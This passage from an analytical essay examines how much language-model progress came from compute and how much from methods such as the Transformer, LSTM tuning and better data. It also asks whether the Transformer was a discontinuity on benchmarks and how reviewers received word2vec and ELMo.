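| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Overall they attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40% to methods. The equation above contains only dates and sizes, so the second row doesn't show how much the Transformer itself contributed. The equation would give an LSTM published in 2018 the same credit for better methods as a Transformer published that year. "Methods" in this table also includes better training text, because the equation can't distinguish better use of data from better data.

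### How much of it belongs to the Transformer

To isolate the Transformer's effect, Ho and colleagues fitted another version of the equation, which multiplies the whole loss by a constant if the model is a Transformer. Comparing 103 Transformers with 127 other models, they found that the architecture lowers the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, achieving the same reduction without the Transformer would take 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At the average rate of progress, a gain of this size takes nearly two years. Epoch AI, where several of the team worked, estimates that the Chinchilla correction was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of progress.

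Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the LSTM to the Transformer, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold. The larger figure may come from a passage about an older result by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, derive a factor of 20 to 50 from the training compute that Vaswani and colleagues reported in 2017. For the lower number, they divide the compute used by the best rival by that used by the base Transformer. They describe this as a comparison on English–French translation, but the figures match the English–German results, and the base model lost to the best rival on English–French. For the upper number, they use the big Transformer on English–French.

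Both calculations also compare a single Transformer with an ensemble of ConvS2S models, and an ensemble takes several times as much compute as one model for a small improvement. Against a single ConvS2S model, the same published compute figures give ratios of about 3 and 6.5. The Transformer scored higher both times, so its real gains were larger than those ratios, but the figures don't establish a gain of 50. Chen and colleagues' improved LSTM matched the big Transformer with less than twice the GPU-hours, which also suggests a much smaller gain at that size.

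These comparisons give one number for the Transformer's advantage. The form of Ho and colleagues' equation makes the advantage nearly constant as compute changes. The gain is a factor of 6.6 for a training run of 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for one a thousand times larger. If the true advantage grows with compute, a single number can't represent it.

### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new designs on the same text. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts, one at a time, with older ones. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss:

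| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gated feed-forward network | Ungated | 1.17 |
| Rotation of queries and keys | Sine waves | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each step | After each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Recent learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

(An optimiser is the rule that turns each training signal into a change of the parameters. AdamW adapts the size of the change for every parameter separately.)

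The gains shrink further in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that reverted the feed-forward network, the position signal, the normalisation and the learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They attribute the gap to the older parts working better with one another than with modern parts. Testing one old part in an otherwise modern model would therefore exaggerate how much that part has improved.

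Together, all the changes they tested at this size, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, came to less than a factor of 10. With the gains other papers report for methods they had not tested, the total was still less than 100, far below 22,000. They also noticed that papers introducing a method report larger gains than later papers comparing several.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. In both families the loss fell along a smooth curve as compute *C* (in FLOP) grew:

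$$L_{\text{Transformer}}=1.9+\frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}},\qquad L_{\text{LSTM}}=1.9+\frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}$$

The constant 1.9 is the irreducible loss, called *E* in the first section. The Transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. According to these curves, an LSTM needs about 7 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and about 25 times as much to reach 4.4. To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute that grows as *C* to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain therefore grows as *C* to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in *C*.

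The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, 0.093 and 0.089, so the changes since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size they tried, unlike the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The latest version of the paper extends the curves to the largest training runs of 2023 and calculates a total gain of 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. The switch from LSTM to Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and Chinchilla's division of compute another 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else in the calculation, including mixtures of experts. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still about 6.5 times larger. The difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small methods that nobody measured.

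The estimate of 3,360 depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% either way, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, objected in a 2026 article for Epoch AI that the extrapolation goes as far as 10²³ FLOP, although the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and Ho says the team would have run larger ones if it had the hardware.

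The measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers could be too large or too small. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on how to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. But they also trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and the Transformer's lead could be greater on long texts. A 2021 study of speech models by Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol independently supports the difference in exponents, since Transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs did there.

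### A fifth of the loss or a thousandfold in compute

The two research programmes seem to disagree about whether methods mattered much, with 5 to 40% of the improvement on one side and a factor of thousands on the other. Most of that contrast comes from the choice of unit. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give these losses for a small and a very large training run:

| Compute | LSTM | Transformer |
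|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.26 | 4.70 |
| 10²² FLOP (extrapolated) | 3.23 | 2.68 |

The loss falls by about 2.6 from the top left to the bottom right. The million-fold increase in compute accounts for 2.0 of that with either network. Changing the network accounts for 0.56 at either size, so the method contributed a little over a fifth of the total reduction.

In perplexity, the size of the network's contribution depends on the order of the changes. Changing the network first lowers perplexity from 193 to 110, a drop of 83, while changing it last lowers it from 25 to 15, a drop of 11. The average of the two drops, the Shapley value, is about 26% of the total fall. Both shares are well within Ho and colleagues' range.

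Yet at 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need more than a thousand times the compute to remove that last 0.56, because its loss curve is nearly flat there. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers its loss by only 0.19, and each one after that by less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, removing the same 0.56 would take about 15 times the compute. A small share of the improvement in loss can therefore correspond to a very large compute-equivalent gain.

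### Progress that depends on the reference model

When a method's advantage over an older one grows with compute, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same Transformer design every year, each time with ten times the compute. If its advantage over an LSTM is 100-fold in the first year, it will be about 240-fold in the second, 600-fold in the third and 1,450-fold in the fourth. Methods would appear to improve exponentially when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against the company's first Transformer, because the design hasn't changed.

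Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with Transformers that use a mixture of experts. As compute grows along its historical path, the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but it stays about twice that of a Transformer without experts. Progress measured against an old method can stay rapid for as long as budgets keep rising, so it doesn't show whether anyone is still finding better methods.

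This may explain part of Ho and colleagues' eight-month trend. Their equation uses the same exponents for every architecture. If Transformers have a steeper curve, large recent models will do better than the shared curve predicts, and the equation can account for the difference only through their date. Their data include models of different sizes from the same year, which should help to separate the two effects. But size and date rise together, and when they tried versions with changing exponents, those fitted about as well as the preferred version, so the published results alone don't settle how much of the trend this explains.

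A newer analysis, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used a general capability score instead of perplexity and had the same difficulty. It had too few starting models at different levels of compute to test whether gains depend on scale, and its direct estimates of the capability gained per year with compute held fixed ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units.

### When better-funded labs also have better methods

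Parker Whitfill raised a different objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that everyone who publishes in a given year has equally good methods. In practice some labs have better methods than others, and this may be related to how much data they use. If the labs with the most text also have the best methods, some of the gains from their methods will be attributed to the text, and the equation will underestimate progress in methods.

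The size of the error depends on the exponent for data, *b*, because the yearly gain is *q*/*b*, so a smaller *b* gives a larger gain. The regression gives a *b* of around 0.04, but controlled experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the method fixed give a much larger value. That suggests an error in the opposite direction, and Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the regression overstates the rate of progress by a factor of nine.

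A ninefold error matters far more in a growth rate than in a total. If the correction applied to the whole trend, the required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and a 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. The full correction is probably too large, because a threefold gain is hard to reconcile with the base Transformer's more than sevenfold gain over Google's LSTM translator. Even so, in his Epoch AI article, Ho called the correction potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

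He also collected the other published estimates of yearly progress. Their error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess, which includes training done after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He doubted that new architectures could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that.

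### Better text as a rival explanation

Some of the measured progress came from better training data. Ho says Beren Millidge makes the strongest case for this, arguing that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Developers used to train models on almost unedited web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text aimed at the tasks they care about.

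In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% as much training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT could not have done without, so some apparent gains in efficiency depend on uncounted compute that others spent training earlier models.

In a September 2026 experiment, researchers separated the progress that came from training recipes from the progress that came from training data. They took a published recipe and a public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and the texts ranged from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to a collection filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers then trained small models with combinations of old and new recipes and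 texts, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice.

With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. Together they were worth a factor of about 15, again less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

This is the most direct evidence that data mattered more than methods during those years, but it probably understates the contribution of methods. The oldest recipe was already a Transformer, so the comparison starts after the largest known change. Many later methods prevent instability, memory shortages and slowdowns when training on thousands of chips, problems that small models don't have. Small models may also benefit more from careful data selection, because they have less capacity to waste on bad text. At the largest scale, strict filtering can hurt by leaving too little text to train on.

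How much a method helps also depends on the test. Filtered educational text helps a model answer exam questions but does much less for its perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The 12.0 therefore can't account for the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which concerns perplexity.

### An attempt at a complete account

In February 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tried to combine this evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts that the Transformer was a huge improvement and that Chinchilla corrected a real mistake. Beyond those two, he thinks changes to the learning algorithm itself have brought less than a 10-fold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. He estimates a factor of 2 or 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 for those they did not test.

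He puts the rest of the progress in separate categories. Some methods made long inputs practical, which he considers important but can't quantify. Engineering for particular chips saves a lot of money, but the savings are limited because chip utilization can't exceed 100%. Human feedback and reasoning training changed what models can do more than they changed the compute needed to reach a given perplexity.

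As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that hardware prices could explain a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8, which multiply to 600. Only the total was measured, and Byrnes chose the four factors to show that his account could fit it. Other combinations would also fit.

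He also disputes Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone might count that repair as a 1.5-fold gain in method. But the growth in the company's compute already includes the new chips in full, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the same improvement twice.

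One reader of the article objected that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested more than a dozen techniques used in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and claimed a roughly twofold gain for one of them, the Muon optimiser. A co-author replied that these techniques fall outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023. The objection is still a reason against using the paper to judge progress since then.

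The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense, despite using roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's published description contains no obvious new method, so the reader took the result as evidence that DeepMind had used methods it did not disclose. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books, so data could explain the difference equally well. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell which explanation is right without training a model on Gopher's text.

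Another reader objected to leaving out reinforcement learning. A small model with reasoning training can match a much larger one without it, which is a compute-equivalent gain, and Ho and Berg estimate that gain at about 10 for early reasoning models. The reader added that data and method are hard to separate here, because a set of mathematics problems with known answers is of little use for reasoning training until someone has invented that training. Byrnes's total for methods is low partly because he counts only the learning algorithm. This suits a comparison with Ho and colleagues, who measured only pretraining, but it omits much of what has happened since 2022.

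### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

These measurements bear on an argument from 2019. In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Adding knowledge about chess or speech helps for a while, but then a simpler system with more search or learning overtakes it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in "A Better Lesson" that human ingenuity had only moved, for example into designing convolutional networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image. He also objected that relying on ever more computation is expensive and can't continue indefinitely.

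The history of language models fits Sutton's description of which methods win. An LSTM is built on the assumption that a reader should take in words in order and carry a summary forward. The Transformer drops that assumption and lets training determine which words to compare. Its advantage was modest at the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested and grew with compute. Most of the cleverer adjustments since then have produced gains of less than 2x.

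On the extrapolated curves, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, so methods matter. Sutton did not claim otherwise, though people sometimes cite his essay for the view that methods are unimportant. His argument relies on computation, which was available to language models at a tolerable price because eight people at Google had designed a network that could train in parallel.

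Brooks's point about ingenuity also applies to data. Between 2019 and 2025, choosing better text improved small models more than better recipes did, and people had to decide what counted as good text. But the 2025 collection used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model, so a learned program now makes part of that judgement, much as Sutton would have expected.

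## Did performance jump when new methods arrived?

A method can produce much of a field's progress without causing a visible jump in performance. Its first version may be only slightly better than a rival that people have refined for years, or its rivals may be improving just as fast. To tell a jump from steady progress, one has to compare the new result with the rate of progress before it.

### Measuring a jump in years

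AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI might develop. Because researchers disagree about whether AI will advance suddenly or gradually, it looked for sudden advances in the history of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extending the earlier trend. The size of the jump is the number of years by which the progress came early:

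$$\text{jump}=\frac{\text{new record}-\text{last record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}}-\text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years beyond the trend. If we didn't subtract the elapsed time, a record that was on trend after a long gap would count as a jump. If the trend is exponential, we do the same calculation with the logarithms of the records.

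AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, which is the average between the first and last points of the chosen period. It requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of 100 years or more as large. A researcher then judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real surprise, in which case the jump counts as "robust".

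### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress on the previous trend. Twelve had a large, robust jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress on its previous trend.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its previous trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Chess programs made no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, did not make one either, although there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

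These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain one. Even so, only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large, robust jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those were confirmed by closer study, 4 of the 50 technologies would have large, robust jumps, and its author suspected that even this was too high.

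The result can also depend heavily on which curve one fits. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic.

### Records in language modelling and translation

AI Impacts did not test a language benchmark, but published scores allow a rough version of its test. In *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, Baevski and Auli (2018) trained a decoder-only Transformer, which Ho and colleagues identify as the earliest in their data, and tested it on the 2013 billion-word benchmark and on WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) had set records on the billion-word benchmark with LSTMs in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) gives the 2019 score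 below, and the translation scores come from Vaswani and colleagues.

| Test | Date | Best single model | Best of any kind | New record holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | December 2016 | 40.8 | 40.8 | LSTM with a cache of recent words |
| | March 2018 | 29.2 | 29.2 | LSTM with added memory |
| | September 2018 | 18.7 | 18.7 | Transformer |
| | January 2019 | 18.3 | 18.3 | Transformer-XL |
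| Billion words (perplexity) | December 2013 | 51.3 | 43.8 | Recurrent hybrid; mixture |
| | 2015 | 51.3 | 41.0 | Mixture |
| | February 2016 | 30.0 | 23.7 | LSTM; mixture of ten LSTMs and a skip-gram count model |
| | January 2017 | 28.0 | 23.7 | LSTM with mixture of experts |
| | September 2018 | 23.0 | 23.0 | Transformer |
| English–German (BLEU) | September 2016 | 24.6 | 26.30 | GNMT; GNMT ensemble |
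| | January 2017 | 26.03 | 26.30 | LSTM with mixture of experts |
| | May 2017 | 26.03 | 26.36 | ConvS2S ensemble |
| | June 2017 | 28.4 | 28.4 | Transformer |

On WikiText-103, the record fell by 11.6 points in the 15 months before March 2018, or 9.3 points a year. The Transformer then lowered it by another 10.5 points, which is 1.1 years of progress at that rate. Half a year had passed, so the jump was about 0.6 years. The same steps give these results for the other series:

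| Series | Earlier rate per year | Transformer's gain | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 9.3 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 years |
| Billion words, single models | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 years |
| English–German, single models | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 years |
| English–German, with ensembles | 0.09 | 2.0 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 22.6 years |

The first three jumps are far below the ten-year threshold. The WikiText-103 jump rises to about 1.2 years with an exponential trend and stays under two years with other reasonable starting points.

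The fourth figure would count as a moderate discontinuity, but it is not robust. Its trend is based on the scores of two ensembles, eight months apart, which differ by 0.06 BLEU. If the second had scored 0.2 BLEU higher, the jump would shrink from 23 years to about 5. Post showed that scoring settings alone can change a BLEU score by up to 1.8 points.

The other trends are also based on little data. Each uses two or three records, and none of the rates is calculated over more than 15 months. A longer series of English–German scores from before September 2016 could change the result. These calculations rule out an obvious ten-year jump in single-model scores, but they don't precisely measure the jump that did occur.

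Ten years of progress is also a very demanding threshold in a fast-moving field. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a single new method would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of about 20,000 on arrival to meet the threshold. Their estimate of the Transformer's gain is equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

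Part of the WikiText-103 gain also came from other changes. With ordinary input and output layers, Baevski and Auli's Transformer scored 24.9, almost exactly the record that the earlier trend implied for September 2018. Giving common words longer embeddings than rare ones and sharing parameters between the input and output layers lowered the score to 20.5. Training on longer passages and providing more preceding text during the test lowered it to 18.7. The version that scored 24.9 was tested without that extra text, which puts it at some disadvantage against recurrent networks that carry their state forward.

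### A bigger step with an older network

The largest step on the billion-word benchmark came in February 2016, before the Transformer. Mixtures of models had lowered the best perplexity from 43.8 in December 2013 to 41.0 in 2015, and Jozefowicz and colleagues then lowered it to 23.7. If the 2015 score dates from the end of that year, perplexity had been falling by 1.4 points a year, and the new result equalled about 12 years of progress at that rate, or 16 years on an exponential trend. If the score dates from January, the result equalled only 6 to 8 years of progress. The evidence for a discontinuity is therefore weak, but it is stronger than for the Transformer on the same test. Thirty-one months later, in 2018, a single Transformer improved on the best mixture by only 0.7 points.

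LSTMs were almost 20 years old by then, and much of the improvement came from making them larger. Widening the network's state from 512 to 2,048 units lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7, and the largest models did better still. The best results took three weeks of training on 32 GPUs.

Some of the improvement came from training methods. Dropout lowered the perplexity of one large LSTM from 37.9 to 32.2. Training also compared the correct words with a shared random sample of 8,192 words instead of scoring the whole vocabulary at every step, which cut the computation for that scoring to about a hundredth. A plain recurrent network of comparable size had a perplexity about 5 points higher than the LSTM's.

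Progress before 2016 may also have been slow because researchers put little effort into the One Billion Word Benchmark. Jozefowicz and colleagues noted that much research still used small collections such as the Penn Treebank, which is about a thousandth of its size. When few teams work on a benchmark, the first to devote substantial resources to it can produce a jump without a major new idea.

### How much came from tuning

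By 2016, new network designs seemed to perform much better than the LSTM on the Penn Treebank. One was the recurrent highway network, which performs several processing steps for each word. Another came from neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program tried thousands of designs and kept the best.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the comparisons were unfair. They gave the LSTM and both newer designs the same parameter budgets and used the same automatic program to choose the settings for each, such as the learning rate and the amount of dropout. These are the perplexities for models with about 24 million parameters:

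| Design | Penn Treebank, as first published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS design | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points, the scores varied by about 0.4 or 0.5 points. They concluded that a difference of one point was reliable, so even the LSTM's narrow lead over the NAS design was probably real.

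Settings had to suit the data as well as the network. An LSTM with settings chosen for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2, a similar-sized collection of Wikipedia text. Choosing settings for WikiText-2 instead lowered the perplexity to 65.9, a larger change than many papers reported for a new architecture.

Part of the LSTM's 20-point improvement came from recent training and design methods rather than better values for old settings. The retuned model used the same embeddings for input and output, and a version of dropout that keeps the same random mask throughout a sequence. Removing the shared embeddings raised perplexity by 4.9 points, and removing this form of dropout raised it by 6.2. Neither method is as well known as the designs they helped the LSTM beat.

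However, the three designs were almost level on a third collection, which tests prediction of individual characters. They were slightly behind the best published result, probably because Melis and colleagues trained them for about a tenth as long. The study compared only recurrent networks, but Chen and colleagues' later experiment, in which an improved LSTM matched the Transformer on translation, suggests that the same problem affected comparisons with the Transformer.

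This retuning did not disturb the trend. Penn Treebank records fell by about 7.4 points a year between September 2014 and November 2016. At that rate, the record would have been near 57.5 in July 2017, when the retuned LSTM scored 58.3. Two months later, *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) reported a further record by letting an existing LSTM keep adjusting its parameters as it processed the test text. Records can therefore improve at a steady rate even when the source of the gains changes greatly.

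### A faster pace instead of a jump

A new method can also speed up later progress. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, according to AI Impacts. The Transformer might have had a similar effect, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If so, its eventual importance would be greater than its first results showed.

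Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress in methods changed by letting it differ before and after a chosen year. They tried every cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after each one, but the difference was pronounced only for the start of 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. Their data are sparse before 2017, and the test could easily miss a smaller change.

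Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose faster after April 2024 than before. Reasoning training is an obvious explanation, because OpenAI previewed o1 that September and other companies soon followed. Ho and Berg's central estimate is that reasoning training gave a gain equivalent to using ten times as much compute, which could have contributed to the faster rise.

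But a single tenfold gain raises performance only once. It can make the trend look steeper for a short time while companies adopt it, but a lasting increase in pace needs something that keeps growing. That could have been the amount of compute companies put into reinforcement learning each year. Better training text, larger budgets and longer reasoning at the time of use could also have contributed. The index may also favour models trained to reason, as Ho and Berg noted of benchmarks in general.

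Reasoning training is probably part of the cause, but the index combines all these influences and doesn't show how much each contributed. Plotting models without reasoning training separately would help test this. If they stayed on the old trend after April 2024, that would support the reasoning explanation, but if they accelerated similarly, that would suggest data or compute was the cause.

### Why the measure matters

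Whether a technology shows a jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps AI Impacts found when measured by energy per weight, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in how well a product did its main job. Jumps of at least ten years' progress appeared in 13 of 16 trends of the first kind and 2 of 6 of the second.

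The Transformer brought a larger jump in training efficiency than in most test scores. In Vaswani and colleagues' table, the least compute needed to reach 26.3 BLEU on English–German translation was 180 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in September 2016 and 77 × 10¹⁸ in May 2017. A month later, the base Transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The compute required therefore fell 23-fold in one month, after falling 2.3-fold in the previous eight. Measured against an exponential trend, that jump equals about 2.4 years of progress, compared with 0.1 years for the best single-model score on the same test.

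Perplexity doesn't measure the gains from some methods. Word2vec isn't a language model, so it isn't in any of the perplexity series above. ELMo's gains appeared in task scores, and the gains from human feedback appeared in raters' preferences.

These methods may have had their largest effect on the range of tasks a single model could handle. Before 2018, a team usually needed a separately designed program for each language task. A few years later, one pretrained Transformer could handle many of them. There is no standard unit for measuring this change and no yearly record of it from before the Transformer, so AI Impacts' test, which needs an earlier rate for comparison, cannot be applied.

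## Did people at the time recognise the breakthroughs?

Experts can see that a method is important before it changes any trend in scores, because they also consider how it works and what else it might do. They may recognise that a result is good, expect other researchers to adopt the method, or foresee what it will make possible. Reviewers of word2vec in 2013 and the Transformer in 2017 judged the results well, and one correctly expected the Transformer to spread quickly. None wrote that it could lead to general-purpose language models.

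The best evidence comes from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, because an outcome seems more likely in hindsight than it did beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975. He gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different ending had occurred. People who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who weren't.

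In Fischhoff's experiment, readers who did not know the ending put the probability of a British victory at about a third, while those who believed it had happened put it at more than half. When asked to answer as if they did not know the ending, people still favoured the ending they had heard. They also thought that details pointing towards it were more relevant. Someone reading an old review today can make the same mistake by focusing on the one sentence that came true.

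### Word2vec at two conferences

Mikolov and colleagues posted their first word2vec paper on 16 January 2013 and submitted it to ICLR, a new conference on how programs learn representations, which rejected it. Ten years later CIIRC, the Czech research institute where Mikolov works, quoted him as saying that the rejection made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict a paper's impact. According to the CSPaper forum post *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, the reviewers rated the paper "strong reject", but the post was written after the 2023 award, so it is weak evidence of what they wrote.

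ICLR rejected Mikolov and colleagues' word2vec paper only from its main track; the bibliography dblp lists it as a workshop poster at the same conference. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*, ICLR received 67 submissions, accepted 23 for the main track, sent 32 (almost half) to the workshop track and turned down 12 altogether.

The reviewers also had to decide before the team released its program that summer. Mikolov now considers the open code very important to word2vec's success, because it let other people reproduce the results. The team did correctly predict in the 2013 paper that good word vectors would become an important building block for future language programs.

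Later that year NeurIPS accepted the second word2vec paper. The three published reviews were favourable but not enthusiastic. One reviewer thought the faster training was enough to justify the paper. Another found the improvements somewhat ad hoc, and the third called them incremental and not very original but still recommended acceptance.

Two of the three reviewers objected to a table that compared word2vec's vectors with older sets, because word2vec had trained on more text. One of them said it had trained on as much as 30 times more, so the table could only show that its vectors were better "as ready-made embeddings". Mikolov and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim an advantage on equal data. They argued that someone who wants the best vectors for an application should choose skip-gram because its speed lets it learn from much more text. They promised to state the difference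 in training data.

The reviewers asked how much the method learned from a given text, and the team answered that its main benefit was to make more text usable. Both points were reasonable. Most people did end up using word2vec as "ready-made embeddings", downloading the vectors and building other programs on top of them.

Some of the other criticisms also look good in retrospect. The reviewer who called the work incremental asked how the team had chosen its settings, and two years later Levy and colleagues found that settings accounted for much of word2vec's lead over count-based vectors. The first reviewer questioned the decision to give each common phrase its own vector. A model that has seen many well-known teams called "Warriors" should be able to guess that a small town's Warriors are also a sports team, but it can't if every phrase is a separate symbol. Later language models instead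 split rare words into parts, so that different words could share what the model had learned about their parts.

The reviewer who called the work incremental also came closest to seeing where word2vec might lead. This reviewer found the results of adding and subtracting word vectors interesting enough to recommend further work, aimed at representing whole sentences. ELMo and BERT later represented words in the context of whole sentences, but they used large pretrained networks instead of vector arithmetic.

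The same conference also accepted *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation*, in which Andriy Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu presented a rival method. One reviewer remarked that Mnih and another colleague had already proposed the general idea in 2012, and that the new paper applied it to variations of Mikolov's recent models. The reviewers thus saw both papers as extensions of existing work, and their opinions about novelty did not predict that word2vec would become far better known.

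Other researchers adopted word vectors within about two years. Sebastian Ruder, who later helped to develop ULMFiT, wrote in *On word embeddings* (2016) that word vectors had dominated the previous year's ACL and EMNLP, two of the main language-processing conferences. He also asked whether the excitement was justified. By then word2vec was well known in the field, but researchers could still disagree about how much it had added to older methods.

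### ELMo and the luck of the draw

ICLR rejected the ELMo paper for its 2018 conference, and a few months later NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, gave it a best paper award. The team may have improved the paper in between, and the two conferences have different audiences, but reviewers can also disagree about the same paper.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested how consistent peer review was when they organised NeurIPS in 2014. They had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of those papers. The conference accepted between a fifth and a quarter of all submissions. Two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

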